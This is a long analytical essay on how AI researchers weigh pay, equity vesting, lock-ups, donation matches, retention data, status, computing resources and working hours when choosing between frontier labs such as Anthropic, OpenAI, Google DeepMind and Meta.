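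In the invented offers near the start, the incumbent pays $850,000 in the first year, and the mission-driven lab pays $400,000 in cash plus $500,000 in private shares. If *v* is what a dollar of those shares is worth to the researcher, the lab pays more when 400,000 + 500,000*v* > 850,000, or when *v* is above 0.9. A cautious researcher who values the shares at 60 cents on the dollar would be $150,000 worse off at the lab. One who expects the shares to double and isn't troubled by the risk would be $550,000 better off there.

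Start-up shares can be worth far less than the last funding round suggests, even when the company finds a buyer, because investors usually have the right to get their money back before staff receive anything. Suppose investors put $2 billion into a start-up for a fifth of its shares, which values it at $10 billion. An early employee with 1% has shares worth $100 million on paper. If the company sells for $2.5 billion, the investors take their $2 billion first. The founders and staff, who own the other four fifths, share the remaining $500 million, and the employee gets $6.25 million. If the company sells for less than $2 billion, the employee gets nothing.

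Buyers can also hire a start-up's staff without buying the company. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Many of the remaining staff stood to receive little or nothing until another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and gave all of them a share of the proceeds. Both groups held equity in the same company, but what each person received depended on a deal that few of them had any say in.

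### Leaving with unvested or locked-up shares

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the company's newly rich staff would leave. Vesting and the lock-up affect the answer differently. An employee who resigns forfeits unvested shares but keeps vested ones, and only has to wait for the lock-up to end before selling them.

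Forfeiting unvested shares is by far the stronger reason to stay. If the $1 million of shares granted to the person in September 2025 vest monthly over four years after a one-year cliff, 14 of the 48 months had passed by the listing. The unvested shares were then worth about $5.8 million at the listing price, before dilution, and a rival would have to replace that amount just to leave the person no worse off. Two months after the grant, when no public price showed the rise, replacing the whole grant might have cost little more than $1 million.

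A rising share price therefore works like an automatic counteroffer. It makes it much easier for Anthropic to keep refusing to match rival bids, because the people rivals most want already have packages that have grown several times over. The lab doesn't have to decide who deserves a raise, and nobody has to seek an outside offer to get one. But if the share price halves, a rival has only half as much equity value to replace.

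The financial incentive to stay is also weakest for some of the richest staff. Anyone who joined in 2021 or 2022 on a four-year schedule has probably vested their whole first grant and would forfeit only unvested shares from later grants. Someone who joined in November 2026 with a $1 million grant at $83 would give up $1 million, which Google or Meta could easily replace. People who joined between about 2024 and early 2026 have the most to lose by leaving.

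The lock-up, by contrast, covers former employees as well as current ones, so someone who resigns the day after the listing can sell on roughly the same dates as someone who stays. It can delay people who need the money to start a company or fund philanthropy, but it adds no penalty for joining a rival.

It could keep people with options from leaving, though. Many employers give leavers about three months to use their options or lose them. Under such a rule, someone with 20,000 options at $2.91 would need $58,200 to buy the shares. If the tax authorities treated the $1.6 million gain as income, a 45% tax rate would add another $720,000. Selling a tenth of the shares at the listing price would raise only $166,000. The easy solution would be to stay until the lock-up ends.

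At first, staff could sell only about a tenth of their locked-up shares. The 315 million shares that became available on the first day were subject to a cap of 10% of the locked-up securities held by non-founder officers, directors, employees and consultants as a group, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). In the offering itself, existing holders sold about 24 million of the 1.127 billion shares, and the company sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

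After the last of the smaller batches is released on 2 February, another 1.7 billion shares can be sold shortly after Anthropic publishes its annual results. For most holders, the last restrictions end by 17 May 2027, 180 days after the 18 November prospectus, and possibly sooner if the first-quarter results come out before then. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year, until 18 November 2027, although part of their holdings can be released after about 180 days.

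Staff who leave for a competitor also lose their special voting shares, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Those shares pay nothing, so a rival has no lost income to make up for. An employee who valued a say in how the lab is run might still miss them.

### The donation match

Anthropic's equity can be worth more than its market price to someone who plans to give money away. When employees pledge shares to charity, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a long-time employee and one for each one pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes reported that about half of the staff take part.

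Anthropic appears to have offered the 3-to-1 donation match, on up to half of an employee's grant, to people who joined before 2025. Those who joined later get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. The match covers only shares that actually go to charity, and the lock-up delays gifts as well as sales, so many employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

Within those limits, charities receive four dollars for each dollar of shares an earlier hire donates, and two for each dollar a later hire donates. A rival without a match has to pay four times or twice as much, respectively, to produce the same donation. The caps make the effect on the offer as a whole smaller. If someone gives away a whole grant worth *E*, and the lab matches a fraction *c* of it at *r* dollars per dollar, charities receive *E*(1 + *cr*).

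| | Older employee | Newer employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 3-to-1 on up to half | 1-to-1 on up to a quarter |
| Shares the employee gives away | $4 million | $4 million |
| Anthropic adds | $6 million | $1 million |
| Charities receive | $10 million | $5 million |
| Rival's pay needed for the same gift, before tax | $10 million | $5 million |

The match raises what a rival has to replace in the earlier example from $5.8 million of unvested shares to about $7.3 million, assuming the cap covers a quarter of the shares. For an older employee with unvested shares of the same value, half of them eligible for the higher rate, the total would be $14.5 million. Tax changes these figures somewhat, because American law limits how much of a year's income a person can deduct for charitable gifts, and someone who gave away a large cash salary could hit that limit.

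None of this requires the employee to believe in Anthropic's mission. A researcher who wants to fund malaria nets still has a strong reason to stay, even if they think Google would build AI just as safely. Outsiders could easily mistake their staying for loyalty to the lab. The match is worth nothing to a colleague who believes in the lab's work but intends to keep the money.

The donation match is expensive for Anthropic's other shareholders because it leaves them with a smaller share of the company. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. That averages $2.30 for each dollar pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the 3-to-1 rate. As longer-serving staff finish giving, the company's recruiters will have only the less generous match to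 offer.

The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is separate from this scheme. Those shares were worth about $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could legally change their minds. The employee match has written terms, which are among the contracts filed with the prospectus. The pledge adds nothing to a recruit's own pay, though it may persuade some recruits that money is not the founders' motive. The founders would lose little power by giving the shares away. Sataua noted that each can part with 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

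## Do retention and moves between labs show that mission outweighs pay?

A report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, a higher share than at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Engineers also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as they moved the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. People who argue that mission matters more than pay can cite these figures, but unvested shares and the donation match also give Anthropic's staff financial reasons to stay, whatever they think of its mission.

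Few of the people SignalFire counted as staying at Anthropic could have been turning down Meta's offers. SignalFire published its report on 20 May 2025, weeks before Meta's bidding became public, and those people had reached their second anniversary even earlier. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* nevertheless called Anthropic's figures particularly notable because Dario Amodei would not match the salaries Meta was offering.

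### What SignalFire counted

The last column below converts each two-year figure into a yearly one, assuming that people leave at a steady rate.

| Employer | Still there after two years | Leaving each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

News accounts disagree about which employees these percentages cover. Fortune (2025) wrote that they covered people hired over the previous two years, but most of those people could not yet have stayed for two years. TechRepublic described people hired between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire says it checked whether employees hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year, which fits TechRepublic's description better.

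Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its cohort is its earliest staff. They joined an unproven lab, so they were probably more committed to its mission than later recruits, and they also held the shares that rose most. Even with both reasons to stay, their retention rate was only two percentage points higher than that of DeepMind's recruits. The cohort must also have been small, and if it had 200 people, a difference of two points would be four people.

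SignalFire took employment dates from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and sometimes forget to update. Profiles also don't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed. This matters most for Meta, which announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023. Meta's AI group has no LinkedIn page, so SignalFire counted the entire company, and the 64% retention rate covers advertising staff as well as scientists.

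A later report, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), gives a rough benchmark. Just over 52% of engineers at established technology companies stay for four years. If they leave at a steady rate, about 72% stay for two. Two-year retention is higher than that at Anthropic and DeepMind and a little lower at OpenAI. SignalFire left the new AI labs out of the four-year comparison because they had not existed for long enough.

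DeepMind's 78% is some evidence against the view that a safety mission explains retention. DeepMind belongs to one of the largest incumbents, yet it kept people much better than OpenAI, which says it exists to benefit humanity. DeepMind's staff may have stayed for its own mission, and contracts may also have helped. Fortune reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict non-compete agreements, which bar a leaver from joining a competitor for a set period. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't.

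### Eight to one with no preference at all

SignalFire does not describe adjusting for the size of the labs or how many people each was hiring. Without that adjustment, the flow between labs can be lopsided even when researchers have no preference between employers.

In a hypothetical industry of 20,000 researchers, one lab employs 4,000 and has 200 openings this year, while a smaller lab employs 1,000 and has 400 openings. Researchers don't care which lab they work for, so each lab in effect hires at random from the whole industry. The large lab employs a fifth of all researchers, so it supplies a fifth of the small lab's recruits, or 80 people. The small lab employs a twentieth, so it supplies a twentieth of the large lab's recruits, or 10 people. Moves between the two run 8 to 1 towards the small lab, even though nobody joined it for its mission, pay or reputation.

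If *N* is a lab's staff and *V* its number of openings, the ratio of moves towards the small lab is:

(*N*<sub>large</sub> × *V*<sub>small</sub>) ÷ (*N*<sub>small</sub> × *V*<sub>large</sub>)

This equals the small lab's hiring rate, *V*/*N*, divided by the large lab's. In the example, the rates are 40% and 5%. Size alone therefore creates no imbalance. A large lab has more people to lose, but if it hires in proportion to its size, the moves in each direction cancel out. The imbalance comes from differences in how fast the labs are growing.

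### Checking the ratios against real growth

Better growth figures appeared in August 2026, when *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data. The firm used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering posts at ten companies. Since 2022 the number of such staff had grown by roughly 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

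A fast-growing lab makes more hires per leaver even if it keeps people no better than other labs, so the ratio has to be corrected for growth. If a lab hires *R* people for each leaver and its staff grows by *g* over the year, the number of leavers is *g*/(*R* − 1). For every 100 people at the start of a year, Anthropic lost about 7 (152 ÷ 21) and OpenAI about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). On these figures, Anthropic keeps people better than OpenAI even after correcting for growth.

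Each lab's hiring rate, calculated from the same numbers, predicts how people would move between labs if nobody had a preference. Anthropic hired about 159 people per 100 existing staff and OpenAI about 118, so moves between them should have run about 1.4 to 1 towards Anthropic, but SignalFire found 8 to 1. DeepMind's 2023 ratio of 12 implies that it hired about 29 people per 100 staff, which predicts 5.4 to 1 towards Anthropic, whereas SignalFire found nearly 11 to 1.

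New recruits also seldom leave in their first year, when they may forfeit all their shares under a vesting cliff. If none did, 63% of Anthropic's staff would be too new to move by the end of a year, compared with 23% of DeepMind's. This assumption roughly doubles the predicted ratio for DeepMind, to about 11 to 1, which is what SignalFire found. The predicted ratio for OpenAI rises only slightly, to 1.5 to 1.

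The close match for DeepMind is partly luck, since Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years while SignalFire looked at moves in 2023 and 2024. Fast hiring could still plausibly explain most of the flow from DeepMind, but it can't explain much of the flow from OpenAI, whose engineers evidently preferred something about Anthropic.

### A year of hiring at Meta, and tenures of 0.8 years

宁明亮Seerning attributes another set of figures, which circulated in November 2026, to an August count by People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data. Over twelve months Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, leaving it with seven fewer after the most expensive recruiting campaign in the industry. People in AI put the yearly loss at about 19% of Meta's research scientists, the highest rate among the four frontier labs it compared. SignalFire's older figure implies a similar rate, 20%,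 for the whole company.

Other counts are more favorable to Meta. Zeki counted 3 hires per leaver in 2025, but its figure includes engineers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined for each one who left over the previous year. Meta may have been gaining engineers while it lost scientists, or its position may have worsened in 2026.

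*People in AI* also found that the median Anthropic researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. That figure is almost no evidence about departures, because rapid hiring alone could produce it. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in the year. A group that grows steadily at that rate and loses no one was half its present size about nine months (ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 years) ago. Half its members would have joined since then, so its median tenure would be 0.76 years.

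The same count also found that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the past twelve months, though this figure was less publicised. If 100 researchers became 250, and about 185 of those were new, only about 65 of the original 100 remained. That loss of 35 per 100 would be five times the rate implied by Zeki's data. Some of the missing 35 may still work there under new job titles that People in AI's keyword search doesn't catch. 宁明亮Seerning warns that the figures come from self-reported profiles and support only rough comparisons between companies. With a discrepancy this large, even rough comparisons need care.

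### Why would engineers prefer Anthropic to OpenAI?

Mission is an obvious possible explanation for the differences in retention. In The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, people in the industry said that experienced researchers can get a good salary almost anywhere, so they look for an employer that shares their values. But the values these people listed included speeding AI up as well as making it safe. The Verge also reported that Anthropic and DeepMind had lost far fewer people to Meta than OpenAI had, so DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, again resembles Anthropic more than OpenAI does.

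Commercial success is a poor explanation for engineers' moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. SignalFire suggests that the popularity of Claude models among developers helped Anthropic recruit, because engineers like to work on products they use. But in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT and was a much more successful business, so engineers who simply wanted to join the more successful company would have moved in the opposite direction.

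Friendships between the two labs are also an incomplete explanation. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so many OpenAI engineers knew someone there, but those ties should also have drawn some of Anthropic's staff back to OpenAI. Friendships do explain why people move in groups. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers leaving DeepMind to set up their own companies were taking friends with them. In August 2026 four of Google's best-known researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left together to start Discovery Loop. When one person's move brings three others, an 8 to 1 ratio reflects fewer separate decisions than it appears to.

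Equity fits the flow from OpenAI much better. Anthropic was worth far less than OpenAI, so its shares had more room to rise, and OpenAI still capped what its profit participation units could pay. An engineer who cared only about money could reasonably have moved to Anthropic. Mission and equity are the two strongest explanations for this flow, but counting moves can't distinguish them because either would lead to the same moves.

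People who left DeepMind more recently seem to have had reasons other than a rival's mission. Five current and former employees told Nolan that the departures were due to large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, shares in labs that had not yet gone public, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and low morale. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta. So many would probably not have chosen Meta if concern about safety were driving people out of DeepMind.

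Nolan's account gives some evidence that purpose matters, but the purpose is open-ended science. DeepMind had reorganised itself around improving and selling its Gemini models, and one former engineer said that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab". In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the match between DeepMind and its longer-serving staff had weakened. The fall from 12 hires per leaver to 2 is consistent with that, though slower hiring alone would also lower the ratio.

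Counteroffers should be a better test, because they put a price on staying. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* confirmed three cases in which Meta offered an engineer more than $1 million in equity, vesting over four years, to turn down a job at Anthropic. Two refused. The third accepted, then left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the grant. These cases don't clearly show that mission outweighed money. An equity grant of $1 million over four years is $250,000 a year, less than a third of Anthropic's average yearly stock cost per employee, so a purely self-interested engineer might well have made the same choice.

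Those engineers also had reasons to leave Meta that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, described a 6,500-person unit where Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data, a reorganisation that Meta's chief technology officer called "atrocious". Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, argued that within weeks Meta's leaders had wrecked a culture that for two decades had given engineers the freedom to do good work.

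The most reliable records of researchers' moves come from government, and they suggest that pay influences where researchers work. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) linked academic publications to US Census data on employers and employees, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades without relying on LinkedIn. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, researchers became more concentrated in large, established companies. Large companies also have the most computing power, so pay may not be the only cause. Broad trends over twenty years also reveal little about the few hundred people who choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, they make it hard to argue that AI researchers as a group are indifferent to money.

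### Jumper, Shazeer and Karpathy

Google lost two of its most famous researchers within 48 hours in June 2026, and its shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026). Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, went to Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, also joined Anthropic. Keenable's *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and OpenAI dominate the AI lab* (2026) lists him among the senior scientists Anthropic recruited, but the listing doesn't show why he moved.

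Jumper and Shazeer announced their moves in short posts on X. Shazeer said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's "exceptional team" and called leaving Google a difficult decision, according to Pulse 2.0. Jumper called DeepMind a "special place" and said he wanted to see what it would discover next, according to Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Neither man mentioned pay, shares or safety in the passages these outlets quoted.

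More detailed statements would not settle much. Departing researchers write for old and new colleagues, and perhaps lawyers, so they have good reason to be gracious. A statement is evidence of a motive only if people with other motives would be less likely to write it. If 90% of those who move for the mission praise their new team, and so do 90% of those who move for money, the praise doesn't help distinguish the two groups. Even an explicit appeal to the mission is fairly weak evidence. Suppose 60% of people who move for the mission would mention it, as would 30% of people who move for money, because it sounds better. Such a statement would then only double the odds that the writer moved for the mission rather than for money.

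OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in the month Shazeer joined, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, so he may have received shares shortly before they became easier to sell. Google's earlier deal with Character.ai had presumably made him rich already, which weakens the case that he moved for money. He had left Google once before, after it was slow to turn his early chatbot into a product, so influence over what gets released may matter to him more than either money or safety.

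Apart from Anthropic's mission, the most likely reason for Jumper's move is the break-up of his team. DeepMind had reassigned most authors of the main AlphaFold paper over the previous year, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, and 13 of the 29 have now left the lab. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. Trouble at Google could explain why both Jumper and Shazeer left in the same week, but the appeal of Anthropic's mission could explain only Jumper's departure.

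## What do status, research freedom and working hours add?

A change of employer can affect a researcher's standing among peers, what they may work on and how many hours they work. Most have more to gain or lose in standing than John Jumper, who already had a Nobel Prize when he left Google DeepMind, so Anthropic could do little for his reputation among scientists. Axios reported that status, ambition and ideological differences can matter as much as money when researchers move. An executive recruiter attributed such moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world".

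### Standing, fame and approval

Status can mean standing among researchers, public fame or the approval of one's own circle. Standing depends on what people who understand the work think of it. An engineer who fixes the worst fault in a training run can have high standing at several labs but no public fame, because none of the labs will talk about the fault. Someone who resigns in protest may become famous within a day, and popular with friends who share their worries, without changing what other researchers think of their work.

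Most AI researchers are new to fame. In *Why AI researchers are getting paid like NBA All-Stars*, Heath (2025) and fellow reporter Hayden Field discussed how technology shows and large accounts on X had begun to announce job moves like athletes' trades. Field noted that when two leaders of Anthropic's coding product left for Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, and returned two weeks later, news accounts covered both moves. Fame helps a researcher who wants to raise money for a company, but it makes changing one's mind embarrassing. Resignations have become public too. The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI’s top talent* describes people posting their reasons for leaving on X and blogs, and a former OpenAI safety researcher who wrote a New York Times opinion piece.

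Researchers, donors and campaigners who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to approve of people who work at frontier labs. Some admire a person who joins Anthropic to study safety, because the strongest models are there. Others think any able recruit helps a lab build dangerous systems sooner. Jacob Coxon took the critics' side when he quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of a reckless rush towards self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Employees who had cited that pledge to defend the lab to friends could no longer do so.

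Many critics stay inside the labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun control. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading the dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic. Status helps these critics because a lab can ignore an unknown employee more easily than one whom rivals would quickly hire. Some researchers may want status mainly for the influence it gives them over safety decisions.

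People will also want more money to take a job their friends would disapprove of, and may accept less for one their friends would admire. To an outside observer, accepting less for this reason looks just like a mission discount, even if the person has no strong views about the mission.

### A good that depends on rank

Most kinds of status are what economists call positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than other people do. A lab that gives each of its 1,000 researchers a $100,000 raise lets all of them buy more, but making them all chief scientist would make the title worthless. An employer therefore can't increase the total amount of status much, though it can choose who gets it.

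A researcher's status depends on their rank within the lab and the lab's rank within the field. Jobs that offer more of one often offer less of the other. The two-hundredth most respected researcher at a leading lab benefits from its reputation but may have little say there, while the same person could lead a team at a little-known start-up. A small employer can therefore offer seniority in place of money.

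Giving one researcher higher status hurts the colleagues who rank lower as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a warning that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that it is "not great to just have a trophy case of researchers". If 200 researchers each wanted another $50,000 a year to put up with a newly hired star's privileges, the star would cost $10 million a year on top of their own package. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid some of this problem by giving much of their technical staff the same title, "member of technical staff".

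Rank matters even to people who don't care about prestige, because small differences in rank can bring very large differences in pay. The research group Epoch AI argues that employers should pay a lot for a researcher who is twice as good if that person can add something that several ordinary researchers can't. It adds that a race between labs makes even a slight advantage valuable. Pay also becomes a marker of rank, so once newspapers have reported a rival's $100 million package, a researcher with $20 million may want more for reasons unrelated to what the money would buy.

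### How a lab's name raises later pay

An employer can't see directly how good an applicant is, so it looks at who hired the person before. Suppose one in ten applicants in the field is excellent, and a selective lab hires 20% of the excellent ones and 2% of the rest. Of every 1,000 applicants, it hires 20 excellent people and 18 others. A later employer who knows only that someone worked there can estimate a 53% chance that they are excellent, compared with 10% for applicants in general.

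The signal weakens if the lab lowers its standards to grow. If it hires 8% of the rest, it takes 72 of them and the same 20 excellent people, and the chance that a hire is excellent falls to 22%. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic became less selective during its rapid growth. If it did, its name on a CV will be worth less to the newest recruits than it was to the first ones.

A signal like this can justify accepting lower pay for a while. If two years at a leading lab raise a researcher's later pay by $200,000 a year for five years, the researcher gains $1 million before interest. They could take $500,000 a year less during those two years and break even.

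Publications give later employers evidence of what an individual researcher can do. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 paper which found that young, highly cited researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry than veterans with an average citation record. Companies may have been responding to the citations or to ability they could see in other ways. Outsiders can't tell who did what at a lab that publishes little, so its staff depend more on the lab's name and on former colleagues who will vouch for them.

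### Colleagues, chips and freedom

Employers can offer recruits status through their colleagues. Meta made a co-creator of ChatGPT the chief scientist of its new lab, and about 20 OpenAI employees followed Mira Murati to Thinking Machines. Anthropic advertises its scientific standing as well as its mission. In a statement to MacLellan, the company attributed its success in hiring to its commitment to safety, but also to its "research quality" and record of breakthroughs, which would attract an ambitious scientist with no interest in safety.

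Working on the leading model has a similar appeal. People who know the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, quoted in The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg is spending megabucks on an AI hiring spree*, said Meta attracted the two partly through the excitement of joining a major AI company and the computing power it would give them. Heath thought guaranteed access to chips was almost as important to recruits as their feelings about a company's mission.

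Daily work depends on the number of chips per researcher. A company with 500,000 chips that gives 20% of them to 2,000 researchers provides 50 each. A start-up with 20,000 chips that gives 90% of them to 100 researchers provides 180 each. The start-up is better for someone who wants to run many small experiments, but someone who wants to lead a training run on 100,000 chips has to join a very large company. Chips also show rank within a lab, since everyone can see whose project gets them.

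A lab can withdraw chips and research freedom much more easily than salary. As ChatGPT grew, OpenAI moved chips from research to its products. Field said that researchers sometimes leave when they lose computing power they were promised. At Meta, workers said they were "drafted" onto AI teams with little warning. "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," a former employee told the BBC, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026).

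A contract can specify a salary, but it can hardly guarantee an interesting research topic for four years. A cautious candidate should therefore discount promises of research freedom, as they would unsold private shares. The same applies to promises of permission to publish. Job offers to postdoctoral biologists showed that many young scientists would accept lower pay for that permission.

The search firm Odgers divides candidates into those who prioritise pay and those who prioritise purpose, and says few do both. This division leaves out people who mainly want good colleagues, a large allocation of chips and credit for their results. Such people could easily choose a mission-driven lab, and a recruiter would probably classify them as motivated by purpose.

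### Why a large cheque may not be enough

Meta was offering $1 million to $1.4 million a year for many AI jobs in July 2025, according to The Verge, in addition to its offers to a few stars. But its best model ranked thirtieth on a public leaderboard, and the company had delayed its next flagship model. Insiders also doubted whether Alexandr Wang, who had no background in AI research, was the right person to lead its new lab.

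A researcher might have to choose between $900,000 a year at a leading lab and $1.2 million a year at one that others think is behind. The second lab pays $600,000 more over two years. But if working there lowers the researcher's later pay by $150,000 a year for five years, they lose $750,000 and end up $150,000 worse off. They also miss two years of learning how the best models are made, which would be hard to catch up on.

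This explains some refusals at ordinary pay, but not why anyone would refuse $100 million, since no plausible fall in later pay is that large. People who turn down such sums must expect even more from their current shares, doubt that they would collect the full amount, or dislike something about the job. Heath reported that Meta's largest packages depended mostly on performance and that people who left early had to repay much of the money. One researcher who had ignored a personal message from Zuckerberg told Heath, "I can't work for that guy."

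Researchers can also lose approval by accepting a very large pay offer. If a researcher leaves an admired lab for a less admired one at ten times the pay, friends will probably assume that the move was for the money, and they may be right. Raising the offer makes that conclusion even easier to draw.

Losing status by joining a weak lab is partly a coordination problem. Few respected researchers want to be the first to join, but if ten arrive together, the lab may no longer be weak. This may help explain why Meta recruited many well-known people within a few weeks. Money doesn't always solve the problem. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but Fortune (2026) still treated defections from it as a sign that new labs struggle to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

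### Researchers who no longer need money

An industry source told The Verge in July 2025 that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could afford to retire. The source said that employers needed these people to believe in their vision and leadership in order to attract or keep them. Heath estimated that fewer than 2,000 people worldwide do research on frontier models. If that is right, a few hundred would be a substantial share of them.

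This is one unnamed person's guess. It is not implausible, but it is probably too low now that Anthropic's listing has made many more researchers rich.

People who can afford to retire may still care about money. Heath, who had talked to people who refused enormous offers, still thought researchers cared about money more than they admitted. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. That concern is reasonable for people whose wealth is mostly in one company's stock, because a fall in its price could wipe out much of what they have.

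### How long do AI researchers work?

No frontier lab publishes its staff's working hours. The best evidence comes from what employees have told reporters, mainly at the Wall Street Journal and the BBC. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarises the Journal's October 2025 report, and TechSpot relayed the BBC's August 2026 findings. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* also describes a schedule that some Silicon Valley AI teams follow.

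| Date | Employer | Hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Google, staff working on Gemini | 60, recommended by the co-founder Sergey Brin |
| October 2025 | Large American AI labs | 80 to 100 |
| July 2026 | Some AI teams in Silicon Valley | 72 (9am to 9pm, six days) |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, during sprints | More than 90 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, most weeks, for an employee who left in 2025 | At least 70 |
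| August 2026 | An AI start-up, ordinary weeks, for the same person | 50 to 60 |

A sprint is an intense push before a release, and employees said some had lasted for weeks. A 90-hour week means working nearly 13 hours a day without a day off. American federal law doesn't forbid such hours, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* pointed out.

These figures probably overstate the average. Exhausted people have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and people who claim very long weeks tend to record fewer hours in time diaries. But weekend work is common, according to accounts from several companies. Meta employees told the BBC that they felt on call even when they weren't working. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, said that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, causing failures elsewhere that kept engineers working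 through the night.

The labs also limit where people work. Brin recommended that Gemini staff come to the office every weekday, and Anthropic requires only some teams to do so.

### Illness and Lilian Weng's move

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026, saying that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name a diagnosis but blamed "consistent stress and workload". She wrote that she had felt guilty about resting while her colleagues hurried to finish the company's first openly released model. She had considered a narrower job there but decided it would not suit her.

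The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement. The Next Web doubted that this job would be calmer, and the reports of 70-hour weeks at OpenAI support that doubt. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) was harsher, contrasting AI founders with earlier ones, who were known for enduring a great deal before giving up.

Weng's explanation is nevertheless consistent with what she did. A co-founder has to worry about funding, hiring and departures as well as research, and 13 of the company's 42 founding members had left by May. She said that she wanted something "more predictable" and "scoped", and a research post at a large company can be both, even if the hours are long. She may also have wanted to be well paid, and OpenAI may have offered her a lot of money, but nobody has published her terms.

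Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, became an adviser to the company in January 2026 after a diagnosis of Lyme disease. Fidji Simo, then a senior OpenAI executive, went on medical leave in April after a relapse of a chronic illness. She told staff that she had "postponed medical tests and new therapies" to stay focused on the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). She stepped back from her role in July. No one has reported that work caused either illness, but Simo's account shows that a demanding job can delay treatment.

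### What workers pay for better hours

The economists Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, measured how much pay ordinary workers would give up for better schedules. They advertised telephone-interviewing jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas and had about 7,000 applicants choose between two positions. One was always a 40-hour office job, nine to five on weekdays. The other had a randomly chosen alternative arrangement, and the difference in pay between the two was also random. According to NBER's *Putting Price Tags on Alternative Work Arrangements*, applicants knew that their choice would not affect their chances of being hired, so they had no reason to pretend to be flexible.

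Most applicants would not take lower pay to set their own hours. On average, they would take 8% less for the option of working from home, and 20% less to avoid a job in which the employer could set their schedule at short notice. Almost 40% would refuse that job even if it paid 25% more than the ordinary one. Applicants disliked the evening and weekend work rather than the unpredictability itself.

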